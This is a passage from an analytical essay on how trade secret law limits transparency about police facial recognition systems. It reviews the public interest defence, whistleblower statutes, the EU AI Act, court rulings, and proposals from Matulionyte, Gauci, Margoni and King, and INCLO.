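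### The public interest defence

Where trade secrets do conflict with access, Matulionyte finds one possible solution within trade secret law, the public interest defence. In common law countries such as Australia and the UK, someone sued for revealing confidential information can argue that the disclosure served the public interest. The House of Lords explained the reasoning in *Spycatcher*, a case about a former British intelligence officer's memoirs. The law protects confidences because doing so serves the public, so a stronger public interest in disclosure can outweigh that protection.

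Her first objection is that the scope of the defence is uncertain. Some judges have based it on press freedom and the public's right to know the truth, which could excuse many disclosures. Others recognise only the "iniquity rule", under which information that exposes the owner's serious wrongdoing was never confidential. A court taking the broader view could excuse someone for publishing the error rates of a lawful but mediocre FRT system, while a court applying the iniquity rule would first ask whether the vendor had done something seriously wrong.

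Australian courts have taken the narrow view. In *Castrol v. Emtech* (1980), the judge adopted an English formula that covers matters such as national security, breaches of law and fraud. Under that formula, the public's interest in hearing the truth is not enough by itself. The defence may also depend on who receives the information. A court might excuse a disclosure to an authority that prosecutes fraud but not the same disclosure to a newspaper or an NGO.

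The judgments Matulionyte cites on the defence all date from 2002 or earlier, and none concerns AI. She is therefore using cases about leaked memoirs and journalists' secrets to predict how judges would treat FRT. Her prediction is reasonable, but a judge who had read about a series of wrongful arrests might accept the defence more readily than she expects.

Matulionyte's main objection is that the defence protects only people who already have a secret and have disclosed it or are about to. It gives nobody a right to obtain one. A police force that wants test data before buying, or a university that wants to check for bias, would gain nothing from even the broadest version of the defence. This argument is convincing, however Australian courts interpret the defence.

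### The employee who knows

She allows for one exception, in which an employee or contractor of the vendor reveals technical information to show that the company broke legal requirements or misled the government about its software's accuracy. If the vendor sued, the employee could argue that biased software misidentifies people, especially ethnic or gender minorities, and so leads to the arrest of innocent people.

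Suppose an engineer finds an internal test in which the software wrongly matches Black women ten times as often as white men. The company's bid to a police force gave only the average error rate and said performance was equal across groups. The engineer could take the test results to a fraud prosecutor. This is the strongest version of the case because a false statement in a bid looks like fraud, which even the narrow rule covers.

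If the bid had left out the figures for each group, the engineer would have a weaker case. Matulionyte quotes a test from English law that requires "misdeeds of a serious nature and importance to the country", and she doubts that selling a biased system, or keeping quiet about the bias, would qualify.

It also matters who receives the disclosure. The police force might count as a proper authority, but it is also the customer and may not welcome news that its new system is faulty. An NGO would probably be keener to investigate, but Matulionyte thinks it is unlikely to qualify. The engineer may also have only a suspicion that the system is faulty. Proving that it falls below a standard could take an independent examination. The engineer would need that proof to justify the disclosure, but the examination could start only after the disclosure.

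The engineer could also face claims that the defence may not cover. Australia has no trade secrets statute, and Gilbert + Tobin explain that an employer can sue for breach of the employment contract or rely on the Corporations Act, which forbids employees to use company information improperly to the company's detriment. Matulionyte doesn't discuss whether a public interest argument would defeat those claims.

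### Would a statute protect the employee better?

Matulionyte draws a conclusion about "trade secret law" from an argument about judge-made law in common law countries. The chapter doesn't consider statutes, which improve the engineer's chances in several places.

Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, courts must dismiss a trade secret owner's claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. A separate exception covers freedom of expression and information. Neither exception requires a misdeed of national importance, so the engineer whose employer kept quiet would have a better argument in Paris than in Sydney. Whether selling a biased but lawful system counts as "wrongdoing" is still open to dispute.

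The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 eases the problem of proof. It protects workers who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, even if they were mistaken, and it covers the disclosure of trade secrets when this is necessary to reveal a breach. The breach must fall within certain areas of EU law, but these include public procurement and data protection, which are both relevant to police FRT. Workers can also go public in some circumstances, for instance when they have reported a breach to the authorities and the authorities have not taken appropriate action.

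Other countries put tighter limits on who may receive the secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosure to an NGO. Australia's Corporations Act protects employees who report suspected misconduct to the corporate regulator, and lets them approach a journalist or a member of parliament only later and under strict conditions.

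These laws undercut much of what Matulionyte says about the employee, but they affect her conclusion about police buyers and NGOs much less, because a whistleblower statute, like the public interest defence, helps only someone who already has the information. Katyal (2019) sees more promise in insiders than Matulionyte does, and in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* she proposes whistleblower protection as one way around algorithmic secrecy, partly because American legislators had been reluctant to act and companies know so much more about their systems than the public does. Her example is Christopher Wylie, who exposed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles. She describes him as one of the few tech whistleblowers to have risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements, so a police force can't rely on a vendor's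 employee coming forward when it decides what to buy.

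## How could secrecy and accountability be reconciled?

### Matulionyte's own proposals

Matulionyte's most practical proposal is a set of criteria for how much police themselves should disclose about each kind of FRT. She proposed the criteria in her 2023 article on police transparency, having found no established guidelines. She considered one-to-one matching, one-to-many matching and categorisation, which sorts faces by traits such as sex or apparent mood. Her criteria cover low-risk and high-risk uses, so police would presumably have to disclose more about a live camera in a shopping street than about a face scanner at a police station's staff entrance.

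She also examined how to address the barriers to transparency. An Australian case illustrates an organisational barrier. Bernot and colleagues write that Australian Federal Police staff tried two face search engines, PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID, in 2023, reportedly without the force's endorsement or knowledge. A force can't list systems publicly if it doesn't know its staff are using them. Requiring officers to register every tool would help with that, but not with a legal barrier such as a vendor's trade secret.

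In *Veido atpažinimo technologijų naudojimas teisėsaugos srityje*, also from 2023, Matulionytė, Limantė and Kavoliūnaitė-Ragauskienė set out the main legal risks of police FRT and recommended changes to policy and law. Recommendations and model frameworks are not binding until a government adopts them. Australia has not implemented the model law on FRT that researchers proposed in 2022. Four of the experts Bernot and colleagues interviewed knew of FRT providers that had ignored privacy assessments or industry best practice.

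None of this settles who should see a vendor's technical information. Matulionyte ends her 2024 chapter by calling for further research on how to balance the interests of AI developers against the needs of police buyers and public interest organisations, but she proposes no balance herself. She had considered how to address the conflict two years earlier, in *Reconciling trade secrets and explainable AI*, but evidently didn't think she had answered the question.

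She is also unclear about when police need help getting technical information. In the body of the chapter they need it to evaluate a system before buying it, but in the conclusion the conflict arises "after acquiring the technology". The timing matters for any remedy because a force that hasn't paid yet can refuse to buy from a secretive vendor, but two years into a contract it can only ask for the information.

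### What vendors would lose

Spina Alì and Yu (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, give two reasons why companies resist disclosure. First, if rivals could copy a system once its maker had opened it to scrutiny, the maker would earn less from its research and might do less of it. Second, other intellectual property rights protect the core of an AI system poorly, so a company that loses secrecy may have little other protection. Gikay (2025), in *Trade secrecy in automated decisions*, likewise expects companies to keep preferring secrecy, because AI patents are hard to get. Gikay argues that neither abolishing trade secrecy for algorithms nor forcing companies to patent them is necessary or justified.

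The investment argument is strongest for weights and training data, which cost the most to produce. It is a poor reason to hide test results from customers. A police force can't choose the better of two products if neither vendor will show how its software performs, so this secrecy weakens competition. Only one of the Australian interviewees considered current regulation sufficient. That person worked in the industry and saw the lack of clear standards as a competitive advantage for their firm.

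The other reason is security. Spina Alì and Yu describe a German artist who pulled a cart of 99 smartphones around Berlin and made Google Maps report a traffic jam. With FRT, the fear is that a wanted person who had the system's weights could work out which glasses or make-up would prevent it from recognising them.

Computer security experts have argued for decades about whether secrecy protects a system, as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They concede that hiding a system's design can make it harder to attack. But a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a company that relies on secrecy may feel safer than it is. People who find a flaw usually tell the developer first and publish later, to leave time for a fix. Hall and colleagues don't call for disclosing every detail, and they cite a warning that open code improves security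 only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

Fixing a face matching engine may also mean retraining it, which takes longer than correcting a line of code. This is a decent security reason to limit who sees the weights. The security case for hiding error rates is much weaker, since knowing how often the software misidentifies women over sixty, for example, would hardly help a fugitive.

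### Showing the regulator in confidence

One compromise is to let a regulator inspect the secret but forbid it to tell anyone. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci criticises the EU's AI Act for failing to distinguish confidential inspection from publication. The distinction is useful because a confidential inspection gives rivals nothing to copy. Courts already do something similar in competition cases, where they can restrict sensitive evidence to a "confidentiality ring", a small group of people who may read it but not pass it on.

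Matulionyte wrote about the 2021 draft of the AI Act. The version adopted in 2024 bans most live police FRT in public places and treats the remote facial identification it still allows as high-risk. Vendors of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation for regulators and give customers instructions that state how accurate the system is. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

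Gauci mainly criticizes Article 78, which requires authorities to protect trade secrets without hindering enforcement. Regulators may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk, but the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary". He argues that a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality, which forces the regulator to litigate for a file it needs.

He would put the burden on the company to justify a claim of secrecy within 30 days, after which the regulator would automatically get access in a secure environment. He also wants secure facilities where technical experts can examine algorithms, and panels of specialists to help regulators who lack the expertise.

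Gauci gives no example of a company using Article 78 to deny a regulator access. The duties for high-risk systems didn't yet apply when he wrote in July 2025, so he could hardly have had an example involving them. He also doesn't discuss the Act's rule on source code, which lets the national authorities that enforce the Act demand the code if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. These conditions are strict, but the rule gives regulators more access than Gauci's account suggests.

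A police force buying a system would gain something from the Act, because the accuracy figures come with the product. But the vendor writes the instructions, and a force that wants to examine the full test data would still have to negotiate for it. An NGO would be worse off, because it would get only what the regulator chose to publish, which might be no more than a statement that the system had passed.

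Spina Alì and Yu thought the draft Act unreasonably favoured confidentiality over transparency. They proposed giving access on demand, under a scheme modelled on the regulation of medicines. EU trade secret law would allow this, since the Trade Secrets Directive does not affect rules that require or allow public authorities to disclose information that businesses have submitted to them. Legislators could therefore give NGOs access to parts of a regulator's file without changing trade secret law. Spina Alì and Yu do worry that the Directive doesn't explicitly oblige authorities to weigh the company's interests first, a safeguard that a vendor would want in writing before handing over its training data.

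### Letting a court or authority judge the claim

Confidential inspection does not settle who decides whether something is really a secret. The EU Court of Justice addressed this question on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a contract to a customer, CK, after an automated credit check. When CK asked how the scoring worked, Dun & Bradstreet, which had done it, cited trade secrets.

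The Court ruled that a company can't use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, a data protection authority or a court must examine the claim and balance it against the person's right of access. The company must also explain the decision intelligibly, however complex its algorithm is.

In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) turn this into a general procedure. The company must substantiate its claim of secrecy, and a competent authority rules on it. The authority records its reasons so that someone can review them, and disclosure must remain as full as possible.

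Suppose an NGO asks for the test results behind a police system and the vendor replies that they are confidential. Under this kind of procedure, the vendor would have to show the authority what a rival could do with each part of the file. The authority might then release the error rates for each demographic group, which the NGO could use, and withhold the test photographs, which are commercially valuable. The best thing about the approach is that someone would check the vendor's claim. Nobody does so at present, and much of what vendors withhold may never have qualified as a trade secret.

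Villasenor, who defends trade secret rights in AI, similarly says that owners who sue for misappropriation must be able to describe the algorithm in sufficient detail. It seems fair to expect the same of a vendor that invokes secrecy against the public.

Someone wrongly identified by police facial recognition software couldn't simply cite CK's victory in the phone contract case, because CK relied on the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Police forces process data for criminal investigations under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, whose right of access doesn't include the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision. Member states can also restrict access to protect an investigation.

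Margoni and King acknowledge that the case arose under the GDPR but argue that its "logic travels" to other settings where fundamental rights are at stake. They focus on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, particularly the summary of training content that providers must publish. Extending the procedure to police FRT would require a further step, probably legislation.

Gauci goes further and finds a presumption in favour of transparency in the ruling. That reading seems too generous, because an authority that balances the interests case by case could side with the company every time. Margoni and King also favour such a presumption, but they base it on the AI Act and the Trade Secrets Directive as well as the ruling.

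Neither of the two neglected groups Matulionyte identifies could use the ruling as it stands. CK had a right to ask because the decision was about CK, whereas a police buyer or an NGO would be asking about a system used on other people's faces. The procedure, in which an authority judges the request, would help both groups only if a statute first gave them a right to request the information.

### Bringing in third parties

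Keller and Aplin start from a public right to know. They see good democratic, economic and other social reasons for making this right effective even though most people lack technical expertise. Matulionyte, by contrast, holds that people with less expertise need less information. But people who can't read source code may still want someone trustworthy to read it for them.

Instead of cutting areas of public interest out of trade secret law, Keller and Aplin would secure the right to know through "third-party participation and public-interest stewardship". Applied to police FRT, a steward might be a university laboratory that receives the engine and its test data, runs its own tests on grainy stills and reports the results in public. An NGO could take part by proposing tests, for example on the faces of First Nations Australians, for whom no official accuracy figures exist. (The laboratory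 is an illustration, not their example.)

They are probably right that exceptions to trade secret law would achieve little. Like the public interest defence, an exception wouldn't make the vendor disclose anything. Exceptions could also be too broad. If legislators excluded "policing technology" from protection, a rival might be free to use a vendor's leaked weights, which wouldn't help anyone who had been wrongly arrested.

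Stewardship has a similar gap, since someone must still compel or pay the vendor to cooperate. A steward also needs money and independence, and both would be at risk if the vendors funded it. If the steward signed a strict confidentiality agreement and published only a pass or fail result, it would differ little from the auditors Matulionyte already considers well served.

If vendors had to cooperate and the steward had to publish, this approach would serve an NGO better than a regulator's private file would. The NGO could influence what gets tested, though it might never see the weights. Police buyers would also benefit, especially small forces without technical staff, which need a reliable comparison of products far more than they need the parameters.

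### Making police disclose

The International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO), whose 15 members include the ACLU, published the most demanding of these proposals in 2025. Its eighteen principles distinguish between what everyone may see and what a suspect may see, so its call for police to disclose source code and training data does not mean that both should be posted online.

Under INCLO's Principle 8, police must publish a system's technical specifications before using it. These include the maker and version of each component, a diagram of how data moves through the system, and its rates of false positives and false negatives. Police must explain how they or the vendor calculated those rates and whether they reflect laboratory or real conditions, including the demographic make-up of the area. They must also say how many images the reference database holds, where the images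 come from and how someone can be removed from it.

INCLO's Principle 13 would require police to give source code and training data to anyone they detain, question, arrest, charge or prosecute after using FRT, and to that person's lawyer. The person would also get a working copy of the software in a test environment, the probe picture with any edits, and the full list of candidates with their scores. Unlike a defendant in New Jersey, the person would not have to show a particular need before getting source code.

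The principles would give an NGO much of the information it lacks, including error rates it could compare across police forces. They would not directly give it the source code, weights or training data. For those, it would depend on INCLO's proposed oversight body, which would have free and immediate access to the information it needs and could order police to shut a system down. However, police must make the disclosure to suspects "without restriction". If that means a suspect may share the material, a vendor's source code could reach an NGO as early as the first arrest, and a competitor soon afterwards.

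The effect on police buyers is less obvious but probably larger. A force that must hand source code to suspects has to obtain it from the vendor first, so it would need to make access a condition of the purchase, while it can still choose another supplier. A duty to disclose would also help a force with little bargaining power, because it could truthfully say that the law left it no choice. INCLO adds that forces should assess the risk of becoming dependent on one vendor, favour products with fewer proprietary components, and fully understand how the system works, which the vendor must explain in plain language.

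This approach takes the least account of the vendors' case. Principle 13 doesn't provide for a protective order of the kind New Jersey judges can use. It also raises a privacy problem, because face recognition training data consists of photographs of other people, and the principle would give them to anyone police questioned after a search. Supervised access at a secure site would give a defence expert nearly as much to work with and would reduce the risks to trade secrets and privacy.

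Some vendors would probably refuse to sell on INCLO's terms, but that may not trouble the network much. In *Eyes on the Watchers*, the report that presents the principles, Cronin, Saavedra Rionda and colleagues say police should be banned from using FRT. They offer the principles as minimum standards, not as an endorsement. A government that wants to keep the technology would have to find out for itself which of these terms vendors would accept.
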